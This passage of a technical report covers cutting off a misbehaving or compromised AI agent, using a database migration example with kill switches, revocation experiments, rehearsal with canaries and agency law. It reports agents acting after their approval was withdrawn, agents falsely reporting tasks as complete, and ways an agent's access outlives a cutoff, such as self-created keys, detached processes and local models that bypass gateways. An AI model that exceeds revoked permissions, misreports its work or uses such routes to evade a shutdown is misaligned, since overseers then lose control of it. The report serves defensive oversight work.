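The fence will probably come too late to stop the write request, because a database usually finishes a write in well under a minute. To stop it, the fence has to take effect automatically at the moment of revocation. Even a manual cutoff helps with the open connection. At 20 commands a second, it reduces the number the agent could send from 288,000 to 2,400.

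The whole agent has a residual window too. If the operator closes carrier *i* after a time *c*ᵢ, and the carrier would have ended on its own after *n*ᵢ, then:

*W* = max over all carriers of min(*c*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

Each carrier lasts until the operator closes it or it ends by itself, and the agent can cause effects until the last carrier is gone. In the table, *W* is ten minutes. If the operator closed the other eight carriers on time but missed the download link, *W* would be almost seven days. If the operator missed the API key instead, *W* would have no limit. A complete list therefore matters more than closing any one carrier a few minutes sooner.

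The operator doesn't have to follow the table's order exactly. Someone worried mainly about a leak could disable the download link and the background process first. A prepared script could take many of the actions at once, and the window would then last as long as the slowest one takes. But some steps have a fixed order, such as blocking new logins before terminating sessions.

The operator should also search the logs again after 14:10, because records of the agent's last actions may have arrived late.

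### Kill switches on sale

Several companies now sell kill switches for AI agents, and the switches cut off different things. In Okta's manual procedure, an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

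This procedure covers much of the protocol's first step. In the example, it would stop the agent from renewing its access but leave all nine carriers in place. Other programs that get tokens from the same authorization server could also lose the ability to renew them. Okta has not yet released automatic triggers for the switch, so it tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure.

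CrowdStrike, a security company, released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the version available that day blocked an agent's access to AI models at a gateway, a program that relays the agent's requests to them. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for cloud services, identities, applications and browsers, and hadn't said when it would be able to terminate agents on the machines where they run.

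CrowdStrike's descriptions of the switch are inconsistent. In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) describes control over model access as a foundation for coordinated containment, which fits the EconoTimes report. But on a product page, CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again across the organisation. According to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can also cut off the agent's access to the company network.

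Customers should check which of these functions work in their version. Terminating the agent and cutting off its network access would stop much more than blocking the model. In the example, these steps could end the background process and the database connection if both run on a machine that CrowdStrike's software covers. The batch job runs on a separate virtual machine and could continue unless that machine is covered too.

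MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a switch that can stop one copy of an agent without stopping other agents running beside it. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one policy flags suspicious agents and another blocks them. An administrator has to apply both policies to each model proxy, a program that relays requests to an AI model, and the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. An agent that reaches a model by an unprotected route would avoid the block.

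MuleSoft also promises that killing an agent will "instantly revoke its tokens and block the credentials it relies on". This goes further than Okta's procedure because it covers existing tokens. The result still depends on which credentials the system has on record and whether each resource checks for the revocation. An API key that the agent created for itself at a cloud provider might not be among them. The batch job also gets its credentials from that provider.

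A switch can also block the agent's tools. MintMCP, which provides a gateway to MCP tool servers, lets an administrator reject all tool calls through the gateway. Existing connections then fail on their next request, whereas ordinary revocation can leave them working. But the switch affects everyone in the organisation, and it doesn't cover MintMCP's own administration server, which clients reach by a different path. An agent with access to that server could keep using it.

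ServiceNow, whose software automates business processes, recommends that administrators respond to a runaway agent on its platform by canceling the runs in progress, deactivating the trigger that starts new ones, and disabling the agent. This comes closer to the order in Zhu and Wang's protocol because it deals with both current and future work. It applies only to runs and triggers on ServiceNow's platform, so the operator has to deal separately with anything the agent started elsewhere.

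### What cutting off the model stops

An agent needs its model to choose each new action. If a gateway blocks access to the model at 14:00, the agent's software can finish the tool call in progress but gets no further instructions. The operator doesn't have to find the agent's credentials first. The API key from 13:20 is still valid, but the model can no longer direct the agent to use it.

In the example, the nine carriers fall into two groups:

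| Without new instructions from the model | Carriers |
|---|---|
| Probably idle | Database connection, API key, application session, and the sub-agent's token if the sub-agent uses the same gateway |
| Can still cause effects | Write request, tool server's tasks, background process, batch job and download link |

Cutting off an agent's access to its model leaves its API keys and open connections usable. If the agent has given an API key to a script or to someone outside the company, they can use it without the model. An open database connection may belong to a program that is still running commands the model wrote earlier. If someone restores the agent's access to the model, the agent can continue using whatever is still open.

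The block also works only if the agent has no other way to reach a model. A sub-agent at another company might use that company's account with a model provider. An agent on a powerful enough machine could run a downloaded model locally, and its requests would never reach the gateway. To prevent this, administrators have to restrict the agent's network access and what it can install.

Blocking the model and revoking credentials protect against different failures. Blocking the model stops new decisions, even if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about. Revoking credentials stops programs that no longer need a model, but only if they use those credentials and a resource checks them. An operator in a hurry could do both at once, then shut down anything else that still carries the agent's effects.

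### Are short token lifetimes enough?

Someone might object that these measures are unnecessary if credentials expire quickly. If every token lasts five minutes, the operator can refuse to renew them and wait five minutes, without finding each copy or notifying each resource. Short lifetimes also work when part of the network is down, because a resource needs only a clock to detect that a token has expired.

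This argument is strong for tokens. If every token and temporary credential in the example lasted five minutes, and the issuer refused all renewals and exchanges, the sub-agent and the background process would lose access by 14:05. The download link would also stop working by then if the agent had signed it with a temporary AWS credential. Deochake's heartbeat design similarly cuts off sub-agents within about 40 seconds.

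The other six carriers are the write request, database connection, API key, tool server, batch job and application session. They could outlast the five minutes because none of them depends on the agent's tokens to continue. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a credential's expiry as closing only that credential, and require separate evidence of closure for everything that came from it.

A company could extend the idea by setting time limits on keys, connections and application sessions too. This would help with three of the six. It wouldn't be enough for the tool server or the batch job, because their credentials are already short-lived and something keeps renewing them. The operator has to know which program or service renews them and stop it, which again requires a list of what the agent started.

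Short token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer. A company with 1,000 agents, each using a separate five-minute token for 12 services, would have to renew 40 tokens a second. If the issuer failed for more than five minutes, every agent would stop, including those in the middle of important work. Longer lifetimes reduce this risk but give a misbehaving agent more time to act.

Time limits are most useful for the carriers an operator misses. They reduce *n*ᵢ, the time a carrier lasts if nobody closes it. In the example, with a one-hour limit on links, an overlooked download link would last another 50 minutes instead of almost seven days. For the batch job, the useful limit is on its running time. A two-hour maximum from its launch at 13:10 would end it at 15:10, however often the provider renewed its credentials.

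## How can an operator tell that the agent's effects have stopped?

By 14:10 the operator has messages confirming that the issuer has revoked the tokens, the cloud provider has deactivated the API key, and the database has terminated the session. Each message comes from the system that carried out the command. To know that the agent's effects have stopped, the operator also needs evidence from the places where those effects would appear.

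For agents that reach their tools through gateways, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu et al.) sets out what evidence should show that an agent's effects have stopped. Each gateway keeps its own copy of an agent's permissions, so a revocation has to change every copy.

### Six stages of a revocation

The researchers divide the path from the issuer's record to the agent's effects into six stages, numbered C0 to C5.

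| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0: committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system may know about it |
| C1: queued | The sender has stored a signed notice for delivery | The notice may not arrive |
| C2: acknowledged | A receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived | The receiver may fail to verify or store it |
| C3: persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The gateways may not have it |
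| C4: enforced | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | A call that a gateway admitted earlier may still take effect |
| C5: effect prevented | No protected effect has come through any listed gateway during a set period | An effect may come later, or through a gateway that isn't on the list |

Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if this condition holds for every gateway *g* in the set *G*(*e*):

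Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

Here *e* is the revoked permission, *G*(*e*) is the set of gateways that might accept it, and *W* is the observation window, the period during which someone watches for effects. C1 to C3 help locate where a notice got stuck, but they aren't enough to decide whether the agent's effects have stopped.

C4 and C5 are both necessary. A gateway's receipt doesn't account for a write the gateway let through a second earlier, and seeing no effects doesn't show that a gateway would refuse the agent, because the agent may not have tried anything.

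Existing completion messages usually don't confirm that an agent's effects have stopped. The optional one in Global Token Revocation, for example, can be sent without receipts from gateways or any observation of effects.

### Why delivery reports can't settle the question

An operator who can see only stages C0 to C3 cannot tell a complete revocation from an incomplete one. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing two runs that look identical up to C3.

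In both runs, the issuer records the revocation and sends a notice, and every receiver acknowledges and stores it. In the complete run, every gateway then gets the notice and refuses all later calls. In the broken run, a receiver fails to pass the notice to one gateway. That gateway still has the old permission, and one of the agent's calls changes a database.

The operator's records are the same for the complete run and the broken run, so any rule based on them must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Analyzing the records more carefully can't fix this.

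The proof has an exception for systems with a stronger guarantee. If every gateway refuses calls unless it has recently confirmed the agent's permission, as in Deochake's heartbeat design, a gateway that misses the revocation notice will still block the agent.

### The experiment with two receivers

Liu and colleagues reproduced the broken run on 16 cloud machines. They cut off receiver B from its four gateways, while receiver A could still reach the other four. Keycloak was the issuer. The gateways controlled access to a file service and a PostgreSQL database, and each test call would create one file or one database row.

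To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. A broader outage might have stopped the agent's effects and hidden the failure to enforce the revocation.

Each of the 30 repetitions had three phases of 225 calls: normal delivery, the fault, and recovery. The researchers alternated the order of normal delivery and the fault, and recovery always followed the fault.

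| Phase | Receiver B's status | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls admitted | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Notice acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Fault | Notice acknowledged and stored | 0 | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| Recovery | Notice acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 |

Every block gave these results. Restoring the missing handoff in the recovery phase closed the gap, which shows that its absence caused the failure. The researchers counted effects from the files and database rows, not from the gateways' replies.

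The figure of 112 reflects how the researchers divided the calls among gateways and isn't a failure rate for real companies. They spread 225 calls across eight gateways, so seven received 28 calls each and the eighth, one of receiver A's, received 29. Receiver B's four gateways therefore received 112 calls, or 49.78% of the total. If only one gateway had depended on receiver B, the figure would have been 28, or about 12%.

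The same gap appeared in a single-machine test where the researchers replaced their gateways' refusal mechanism with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing access rules. In all these tests, they wrote the software that matched a Keycloak session to an agent's permission, so the results don't describe an existing product.

### Sending the notice again

Checking the issuer for notices can help, but only if the issuer still has the notice. In another test, Liu and colleagues had receiver B request notices from Keycloak instead of waiting for Keycloak to send them. B's gateway accepted the agent's calls before the request and refused all 225 afterwards.

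This method can't repair the fault in the main experiment, because once receiver B acknowledges a notice, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending and has nothing left to hand over. The researchers suggest starting the repair when a gateway's receipt is missing, keeping the notice pending until the gateways enforce it, or giving gateways another source they can read directly.

### The test with a live agent

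The main experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, but a real agent reacts to what happens. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and worked on ten tasks involving files or databases.

The researchers ended the agent's session at Keycloak after its first tool call finished but before it received the result. They waited until both receivers had verified the notice, then let the agent continue. They ran each task this way twice with normal delivery and twice with the notice stopped at the receiver.

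| | Normal delivery | Notice stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects after the revocation | 0 | 145, in 16 runs |

The large difference in calls is partly because an agent tends to stop once its calls are refused, here after about two more calls, and carries on if they succeed. The two totals therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

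With normal delivery, the agent stopped after its first call in three runs, which the researchers recorded as "no exposure", not as successful revocations. With the fault, the agent made no later calls in two runs and made calls that changed nothing in two others. An operator who saw one of those four runs might have concluded that the revocation had worked.

The agent was weak by current standards. Only four of its 60 runs passed MCPMark's check of the finished task, and 20 of the 60 involved no revocation. The test is good evidence that an agent can keep acting through an outdated gateway, but weaker evidence of how much a more capable agent would achieve that way.

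### Results that went against the researchers

Liu and colleagues also report two predictions that failed. They simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways, having set limits on cost and other measures in advance. One method sent notices directly to the gateways and let them recover any they missed by other routes. In another, gateways regularly read a signed log.

| Share of gateways cut off from direct notices | Method | Outdated calls admitted per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within the 8.1-message limit? |
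|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct notices with repair | 0.88 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Direct notices with repair | 1.66 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

The repair method let through far fewer outdated calls but exceeded the message limit when the fault affected half the gateways. Although a company might accept the extra messages, the researchers kept their limit and recorded a failure.

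The researchers had also predicted that a schedule based on risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with equal treatment. In a test based on 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, the schedule did slightly worse than equal treatment, though the margin of error included no difference. These failed predictions don't undermine the main finding, but they weaken any claim to a generally better way to distribute revocations.

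### What evidence should an operator collect?

The operator should finalize the list of resources to check before the cutoff begins. Liu and colleagues' checking program records the gateways, the expected calls and the observation window at the start, and rejects later changes. Otherwise, someone could drop a gateway that doesn't respond and get a passing result from the rest.

If an agent's effects can continue in several ways, the operator needs a wider list that includes the agent's keys, jobs, links and application sessions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that organisations training or testing highly capable agents map possible persistence mechanisms, the ways an agent could remain active or keep its access.

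For each item on the list, the operator needs evidence from the resource itself. If a load balancer spreads requests across several gateways, the operator has to test each gateway separately or get a receipt from each one, because the revoked token may fail at one gateway and still work at another. When each request goes at random to one of eight gateways and only one gateway is out of date, a single test has a seven-in-eight chance of missing it, and five tests would all miss it about 51% of the time.

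A successful task is not evidence that the agent's effects have stopped, either. In tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an agent's approval just before its first change. Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet each made unauthorised changes in all three of its runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it checked the outcome, not whether the agent still had permission.

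Liu and colleagues compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight constructed cases of which only one was truly complete:

- "The receiver has stored the notice" gave seven wrong verdicts.
- "Every gateway has returned a receipt" gave five wrong verdicts.
- The full rule, which also requires evidence about effects, gave none.

The researchers had built these cases to test their own program, so the counts illustrate the errors and don't measure how common they are.

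Some services report nothing an operator can use. Their verdict should be "unknown", and as in Zhu and Wang's protocol, waiting doesn't turn it into a success. The operator can then treat the service as still open and, for example, block the network route to it. Liu and colleagues also make a violation permanent in the record, so a late receipt can't erase the record of an effect that has already happened.

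Lu recommends giving the final check to an independent verifier, a program or person separate from the software that performed the shutdown. Neither that software nor the agent should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier can check whether a process is running or a permission still works without understanding the agent's task. In an emergency, Lu recommends starting the check after the shutdown so that it doesn't delay the stop.

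On one machine, the program from Liu and colleagues took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds to store observations of 10,000 calls, because it saved each item separately. It then usually reached a verdict from the stored records in less than 26 milliseconds.

### Rehearsing the cutoff

An operator can find many gaps before an emergency by practising on a harmless agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running drills and simulations, and testing controls before deploying them. The rehearsal below is designed for the migration example, and no one has reported running it.

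The harmless agent is a script with accounts set up like the real agent's but with access only to dummy data. For each carrier, it starts one canary, a harmless action that leaves a visible record if the carrier still works.

| Carrier | Canary | Where to look for a late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted write request | A write that waits behind a lock, which the tester releases after the cutoff | The dummy database table |
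| Sub-agent's token | A request for a dummy record every ten seconds | The resource's access log |
| Database connection | A new numbered row every ten seconds | The dummy database table |
| API key | A harmless call from another machine | The cloud service's log |
| Tool server | A scheduled task that creates a dummy invoice every minute | The billing service's test account |
| Background process | A small upload from a process that has left its original group | The destination storage |
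| Batch job | A machine in an Auto Scaling group that writes the time to a file | The file and the list of running machines |
| Download link | A download of a dummy file from outside the company | The downloaded file and the storage log |
| Application session | A change to a dummy record, using a saved cookie | The record's history in the application |

Khan's tests of agent frameworks provide a good model for the details. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation and logged each effect at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take it back. The rehearsal could go as follows:

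1. The tester writes down the resources to check, the length of the observation window and what counts as a failure.
2. The tester starts the canaries and confirms that each one works. A broken canary would otherwise look like a successful cutoff.
3. An operator who hasn't seen the script follows the company's emergency procedure and says when the agent has stopped.
4. The canaries keep trying, with a number on each attempt, until the observation window ends.
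5. The tester compares the attempts with the records at each resource and marks each carrier "closed", "open" or "unknown".
6. The tester repeats the exercise with one carrier deliberately left open, to confirm that the checks detect it.

Some canaries stop making attempts when the cutoff works, which can hide credentials that are still valid. For example, if the operator kills the container, the background process stops uploading, but a copy of its cloud credentials might still work. The tester should therefore also try each credential from a separate machine.

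The numbered attempts also measure the residual window. If the database accepts a row at 14:01:50 and refuses the next at 14:02:00, the connection closed during those ten seconds. A company can use these measurements to find the slowest part of its procedure.

The observation window has to include each carrier's next renewal, retry or scheduled run. If the operator revokes the batch job's role sessions but forgets to stop the machine, the machine can regain access up to about six hours later, so a one-hour rehearsal could miss the mistake. The tester also has to allow for late audit logs before marking anything as closed.

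A pass would show that the procedure closed these nine routes with these settings, and that none produced an effect during the observation window. It would be much stronger evidence than success messages, because each canary worked before the cutoff and the tester looked directly for its effects.

This test would not show that the list of nine carriers is complete. A real agent might create a tenth that nobody thought to include, or hide one of the nine better than the script did. To test the search, a colleague could add some carriers without telling the operator or the tester which ones, and reveal them only at the end.

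One successful rehearsal would not show that the procedure is reliable. Even after 30 independent rehearsals without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. A pass also becomes weaker evidence as the systems change, so Lu calls for a new check whenever someone alters the relevant configuration. For the migration agent, a new tool server or a change to how long a role's credentials last would be reason enough to repeat the rehearsal.

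## What can a cutoff not undo, and what damage can it do?

A cutoff prevents further effects but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and stopping a task partway can itself cause harm. Even if every carrier has closed by 14:10, the customer records the agent copied are still wherever it put them, and the migration is half finished.

### What revocation can still prevent

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. For a single customer record, the stages look like this:

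| How far the agent has got | What revocation does | What else the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't read the record | Blocks the read | Nothing more is necessary |
| It has stored a copy | Leaves the copy in place | Delete the copy or restrict access to it |
| It has asked a service to send the copy | Doesn't cancel the request | Ask the service to cancel it |
| An outsider has received the copy | Nothing | Ask the outsider to delete it |

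Nobody can take back information from a person who already has it. If someone downloaded a file through the agent's link at 13:55, they still have it after the company disables the link at 14:09. The company can only work out which records the file contained and warn the customers. Passwords and keys are a partial exception, because changing them makes the stolen copies useless.

Some effects are permanent, so it helps to identify them before the agent starts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions by whether a later action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. An agent could then create a database freely but would need approval to email every customer.

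### When nobody knows whether a request succeeded

Suppose the agent ordered a year's storage from the new cloud provider at 13:58 and the request timed out. The provider may never have received the order, may have charged the company and sent a reply that didn't arrive, or may still be processing the order. Revoking the agent's access stops it from ordering again but doesn't reveal which of these happened. An operator who takes over the migration might pay twice if they repeat the order, or end up without storage if they don't. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the outcome as unknown and keeping the money reserved until the provider confirms what happened.

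The obvious precaution is to check before repeating the order. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works, using simulated services, nine recent models and 25,930 runs with deliberate faults. The strongest models, instructed to perform each action exactly once, gave these results:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
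| The original request was still in progress | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Checking works when only the reply was lost, because the completed action is visible, but not when the request is still in progress, because that looks the same as a request that never arrived. Li proves that no method based only on checking can always avoid duplicates. To complete the order when the original request is lost, the method must eventually resend it, say within ten minutes. If the original was just slow and takes effect after that, the company gets two orders.

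A guaranteed time limit would solve this. If the provider finishes or drops every request within a time *Δ*, and its records are at most *λ* out of date, the operator can wait *Δ* + *λ* and then check the records. With a 90-second limit and a two-minute delay in the records, the operator would wait three and a half minutes. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Newer models handle slow requests better, but still not reliably. *RetryBench* (2026) cites Li's study, which found duplicate rates of 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra.

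An idempotency key is a more dependable remedy. The sender attaches this identifier, which is not a credential, to a request and reuses it on every retry so that the service performs the action only once. When Li made every simulated service accept these keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For every remaining duplicate, the agent had omitted the key or changed it on a retry.

A database can provide similar protection. In *UndoBench* (2026), simple retrying duplicated the action in all 400 runs of five workflows without a safeguard, but in a database migration, a rule against duplicate entries blocked every repeat attempt.

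An operator who repeats the storage order should therefore reuse the agent's original idempotency key, if the logs contain it, after checking that the provider will recognise the key from a different account. The operator should not rely on the agent's own report, because in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Undoing a half-finished migration

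*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) presents a method for cleaning up partly finished work. Long database transactions hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones so that other work can run in between. The system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

Each compensating transaction is a counter-step for one original step. If *T*ᵢ is a step, *C*ᵢ is its counter-step, and the saga fails after step *j*, the whole sequence is:

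*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The counter-steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. According to arc42's *Saga pattern*, they do not fully restore the original state, because audit records remain and other programs may have acted on data they read in the meantime.

The migration could have these steps:

| Step | Counter-step | Access the counter-step needs |
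|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new database | Delete it | Administrator rights at the new cloud service |
| 2. Stop customers from changing their accounts | Allow changes again | Administrator rights in the customer application |
| 3. Copy the records | Delete the copies | Permission to delete data in the new database |
| 4. Switch the company's programs to the new database | Switch them back and copy over any changes made since | Control of the programs' settings and permission to write to the old database |
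| 5. Delete the old database | None, without a backup | Not applicable |

If the cutoff comes during step 3, customers still can't change their accounts. Because the old database is still complete, the operator can restore customers' access first and keep the copied records until investigators have examined them. Strictly reversing the steps would mean deleting the copies before restoring access, but Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that counter-steps don't always have to run in exact reverse order.

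Step 5 is the pivot, arc42's term for the step after which a saga can only go forward. If the agent has already deleted the old database, the operator has to finish the migration by other means.

### Counter-steps need credentials too

A counter-step is a new action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it needs its own permissions and can itself fail. In the migration, the agent had most of the access the counter-steps need until the operator removed it at 14:00. If the operator also denied every action to the CopyWorker role, a clean-up program using that role would fail too. If nobody else has administrator rights at the new cloud service, the company can't delete the new database.

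The company should therefore create a recovery account before the migration starts. The account should have only the permissions in the table's last column, and the agent shouldn't be able to use it. The operator can then revoke all of the agent's access and still clean up.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) instead propose attaching the counter-step to the token that permits the original step. They argue that authority to incur a cost should come with the authority and instructions to remedy it. This would help when an agent delegates work to another company's agent, which receives the token but not the original plan. But ordinary revocation would disable the counter-step along with the token, so the service would have to keep accepting a revoked token for the counter-step alone. Common token formats have no place to record a counter-step, and Bhatia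 and Neuman report no test of the idea.

They also suspect that easy recovery could make developers less careful about preventing mistakes, though nobody has measured this in systems of several agents.

### Should the agent clean up after itself?

Restoring the agent's access so that it can clean up may cause further damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, where an agent's code failed after making some of its changes and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, continuing did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the cases, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

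Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an action, four destroyed existing data, and six made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Almost all the confirmed cases came from a shopping application, many involved older models, and the agents were trying to finish their tasks, not undo them, so the rate may differ for a current model cleaning up a database. Still, these agents had no known reason to misbehave, unlike one that an operator has just cut off.

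Outside guidance can help a model finish an interrupted task safely. Zhu and colleagues gave two language models 58 interrupted tasks, with a separate check that blocked unsafe actions. The models reached a confirmed safe completion in 30 when a planning program recommended each next action, but in nine when they had only the evidence. The planner started with a list of everything the services might have done, which an operator in an emergency is unlikely to have.

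There is little research on cleaning up after a revocation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any way to roll back changes. None tested reversing a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

### Stop at once or let the step finish?

Bhatia and Neuman give an example in which stopping an agent correctly still hurts its user. A personal assistant agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, then starts sending the application documents. The letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor halts the process. This protects the user's data, but the application is incomplete and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before it stops,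 though they acknowledge the user may be asleep or offline.

An operator faces a similar choice. As a rough rule, letting the current step finish does less harm if:

*h* × *t* < *H*

Here *h* is the harm the step does per second, *t* is the number of seconds left, and *H* is the extra harm from leaving it half done.

The operator should immediately stop an agent that is copying customer records without a reason, because the copying does harm every second and a half-finished copy leaves the old database intact. The operator should also stop an unfinished database transaction immediately, because the database will undo it. But if the agent is switching the company's programs to the new database and needs another 20 seconds, stopping it could leave some programs writing to the old database and others to the new one, and someone would have to reconcile the two.

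The rule requires estimating *h*, which is hard if an attacker may control the agent. It is then usually safer to stop the agent and have a person or trusted program complete the switch. An abrupt stop can also cut off helpers that other agents share, or trigger a task set to run when the agent's signal disappears.

Another option is to reduce the agent's permissions without removing them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal and technical system that includes this option for cases where complete termination would cause significant loss. For instance, the migration agent could keep only its permission to restore customers' access. That might suit an agent that has misunderstood its task, but a hostile one could refuse to help or misuse its remaining permissions.

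### The EU's requirement for a safe halt

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

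A database migration agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, revoking its tokens during step 3 might not be enough, because customers would still be unable to change their accounts after the agent halted.

### Can the company be liable for what the agent agrees to later?

Suppose the agent has ordered storage from a supplier every week for months. The company withdraws the agent's permission, but the agent's session in the business application is still open, and at 14:05 it orders more. The supplier doesn't know the permission was withdrawn, so the company may still have to pay.

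The reason is a distinction in agency law, which governs how one person can act for another, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, defines two kinds of authority:

- Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to the agent.
- Apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes about the agent's authority, if that belief comes from the principal's words or conduct.

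Ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has permission. Months of paid orders could support the supplier's belief, but a message at 14:01 saying the agent no longer acts for the company would undermine it. The operator should notify suppliers and other business partners as part of the cutoff.

Even actual authority may not end at the moment of revocation. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. It is unclear what would count as notice to an AI agent, which may get no sign of a revocation until a service refuses its next request.

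Blycha and colleagues apply the rule on apparent authority to AI agents but cite no decided case that does so. Besides the Restatement, they rely on *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man had presented someone as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. He was still liable to a trader who kept dealing with the agent without knowing about the insanity. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so a court would have to decide whether and how the rule extends to software.

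Blycha and colleagues argue that ordinary notices are too slow for an agent that deals with many businesses at machine speed. Their system would send each revocation to the software that every business partner uses to check the agent's authority. A partner that accepted an order after a failed check would then struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. Contracts could also specify that a revocation sent this way counts as notice. Whether an entry in a public register would count for businesses without such a contract depends on legislation.
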